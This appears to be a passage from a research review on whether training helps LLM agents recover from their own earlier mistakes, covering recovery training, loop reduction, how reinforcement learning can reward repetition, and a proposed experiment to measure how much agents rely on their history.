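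On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original model solved 20.2% of tasks. Supervised recovery training raised this to 25.8%. The full method, which includes a recovery version of reinforcement learning, reached 34.8%, compared with 28.0% when ordinary reinforcement learning was used instead. An AI judge, with manual checks, also found higher recovery rates after all five types of error studied. But each failed history came with the files left by the failed attempt, so the agent may have become better at repairing files without changing how it interprets its earlier actions. The training prompt also said that the previous attempt had failed, so the agent may not have learned to doubt its earlier actions without such a warning.

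Training an agent on its own runs does not automatically teach it to recover from mistakes. He, Chang and colleagues (*PivotOPD*, 2026) used a program that could calculate the shortest route to success in ALFWorld's household tasks. They called an action a pivotal mistake if it lengthened that route or made success impossible. They then trained Qwen3-8B by on-policy distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information scores the responses of the model being trained. The overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%.

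Training had taught the model to avoid the mistaken action, whose median probability fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001. But the right action still had a probability below 1% at every pivotal turn they evaluated, so the model almost never sampled it and had few chances to learn from it. Their method has a teacher name good actions for the turns after a mistake and trains the student to take them. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model recovered more than three times as often as one trained by standard distillation.

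An earlier experiment in the same paper is more informative about the effect of the history itself. He and colleagues replayed 72 failed runs. Replacing the first pivotal mistake with the right action raised success from 8% to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place but forcing the right action on the next two turns raised it to 58%. If the recorded mistake had strongly misled the model, we would expect a lower success rate in the second case. The two forced actions may have offset some harm, but much of the damage seems to have come from the situation the mistake put the agent in.

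In *Pushing the Error Frontier*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start teaching the agent at the point where its own run becomes unreliable. They pick the five most uncertain decisions in a run and sample eight new responses at each. Teaching starts where another action wins the most votes relative to the one the agent took, with a minimum of three. The agent reviews what happened next and writes a short rule, such as checking the requested color before choosing a product. Training then brings the agent's predictions without the rule closer to its predictions with the rule. With Qwen3-4B, this raised success on familiar types of ALFWorld task to 93.6%, 10.8 points above the best competing method. The point where teaching started also moved later in the run as training went on. Neither result shows whether the agent relies less on its earlier output.

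Imitating another model's runs can also produce more recoveries. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a teacher model's terminal runs, cut off at different lengths. The table shows successful attempts on Terminal-Bench.

| Tokens kept from each run | Successes after an error | Successes without the error | Share after an error |
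|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 61 | 17 | 78% |
| 8,192 | 72 | 25 | 74% |
| 12,288 | 82 | 29 | 74% |
| 16,384 | 83 | 27 | 75% |

Recoveries from errors increased with longer examples, but error-free successes increased at least as fast, so the gain looks like general improvement. The counts also leave out failed recoveries. At the longest setting, successful runs took 12.7 steps on average, up from 10.8 at the next-longest setting, which Dang and colleagues interpret as excessive persistence.

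### Learning from loops

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, measured repetition as well as success. They define a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result. Whenever an agent looped in training, they paired the repeated call with the next different, non-looping action in the same run, and used DPO to make the agent prefer the later action. On CodeGym, a set of tool-use tasks, the harness summarized Qwen3-8B's history whenever it grew past 4,096 tokens. Training cut the share of runs with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%.

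Part of this drop comes from runs getting shorter, from 15.0 steps to 4.7. If the chance of a first loop at each step had not changed, shorter runs alone would have cut the share only to about 23%. So the agent also seems to have become less likely to loop at each step. This calculation is rough, because avoiding loops also shortens runs.

Task success barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Before training, 85% of runs with loops failed, compared with 68% of those without. If loops had caused that whole difference, removing them from 51% of runs would have raised success by almost 9 points. Hard tasks probably caused much of both the looping and the failure. But Qwen3-32B gained 7.1 points, so loops may do more harm to an agent that could otherwise finish.

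Many of these loops seem to come from too little history. In 300 histories, Chen and colleagues either kept or removed the record of the last completed call. The untrained model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Training that reduces such loops may therefore teach an agent to use its history more. Repeating this test on the trained model would help show what training changed.

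In one comparison, training an agent on its own histories was not enough to remove most of the looping. Training with these histories on only the better actions left loops in 37.7% of runs. Also contrasting the better actions with the agent's own repeated call reduced this to 6.1%.

### Other explanations for the gains

An agent that chose better at every step would succeed more often even if its reliance on history stayed the same. The agent in *ReTerm* also improved from 73.3% to 93.3% on a mathematics contest that requires no long interaction with an environment. The gain is only six problems out of 30, but it suggests that recovery training also improved abilities other than recovery.

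In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the skill explanation by giving a model the same situations before and after reinforcement learning. On a coding task, the trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of situations, but in 67.3% after a planted error. On FrozenLake, the grid-crossing game, the figures were 42.8% and 65.7%. Better skill at every step cannot explain this difference.

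In FrozenLake, an error moves the player, so the trained model may just be better at finding its way back. The coding result is a more direct test of reliance on the history, because the agent submits a complete program each turn and a bad draft doesn't limit what it can submit next. But the trained model may rely less on the draft or may just be better at fixing it. Another model wrote the planted faults, so the agent's own errors might have a different effect.

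More reasoning before acting could also explain some of the gains. In the button task, reinforcement learning without written reasoning barely matched the untrained model with reasoning, and doubling the allowed length of the reasoning brought the 2-billion-parameter model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter one. More reasoning is less likely to explain the drop in frequency bias, because Schmied and colleagues measured that bias by scoring each button directly.

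The harness may also remove the history that would have caused the problem. It removed the earlier reasoning of the thinking models that resisted planted errors. A trained agent that finishes sooner leaves the harness less to summarize. But Chen and colleagues' results do not depend on summaries. A version of their model with more varied training looped in 10.1% of runs when it kept its full history, compared with 29.0% before training.

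### When reinforcement learning rewards repetition

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen repetition, because it usually rewards a whole run and not each step. In the method Xie and colleagues used, an attempt's learning signal depends on its reward $R_i$ relative to the other attempts at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, its signal is about +3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. Suppose the successful attempt ran the same search three times. Training then makes all three calls more likely, even if two were useless. Over many tasks, this effect should cancel out if useless repeats are equally common in successes and failures. Repetition grows when it is more common in successes, for example because retrying an unreliable command often works. If all 16 attempts fail, the signal is zero and the agent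 learns nothing from them.

*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a coding agent whose score rose from 29.7% to 33.3% during reinforcement learning while its average run grew from about 36 turns to 76. The number of degenerate runs rose from 23 to 194, but that count also includes runs where the agent gave up early or edited nothing, so it does not measure repetition alone. In *RAGEN* (2025), a model choosing between two options gave varied reasons before training and nearly identical ones after 150 steps. The model need not have copied these reasons from its history, since it could have learned a stock phrase and used it in every run.

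Changing the reward during training can discourage repetition. In the button task, a bonus for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons the model tried from 50% to 70%. In CodeGym, reinforcement learning with a penalty for each looping call cut the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 15.0%. However, penalizing repeats could also stop an agent from making a sensible retry.

### A comparison that would isolate the cause

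A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same teacher and the same number of labeled steps. The first copy would learn from the teacher's runs. The second would attempt the tasks itself and learn what the teacher would have done at each step. Its attempts would also lead to unfamiliar files and errors, so the third copy would learn from the same situations, with the second copy's earlier actions removed from the history and any necessary facts supplied separately. If only the second copy came to rely less on its earlier actions, the benefit would have to come from seeing its own actions in training. A fourth copy, trained by reinforcement learning on task success, would show whether rewards have the same effect.

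Researchers would then stop runs just after a natural error and test each copy twice, once with the error in the history and once with a correct entry of the same length in its place. The files would match the correct entry both times. The measure of reliance is

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{good action} \mid \text{corrected history}) - P(\text{good action} \mid \text{history with the error})$$

Suppose the untrained model chooses well 60% of the time when the error in its history has been corrected and 40% when the error is left in. If training raises these figures to 80% and 60%, the model has become more skilled but is just as reliant. If training raises them to 70% and 68%, the reliance has nearly disappeared. The tasks must be hard enough that neither figure approaches 100%, because the gap could then shrink even if the model were just as reliant. The researchers would also need to keep the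 harness and the amount of reasoning allowed the same, and to test with errors made by both the untrained model and each trained copy.

The test should include cases where a necessary fact, such as a customer's order number, appears only in the history. A model that had learned to ignore its history would have a small gap but fail these cases.
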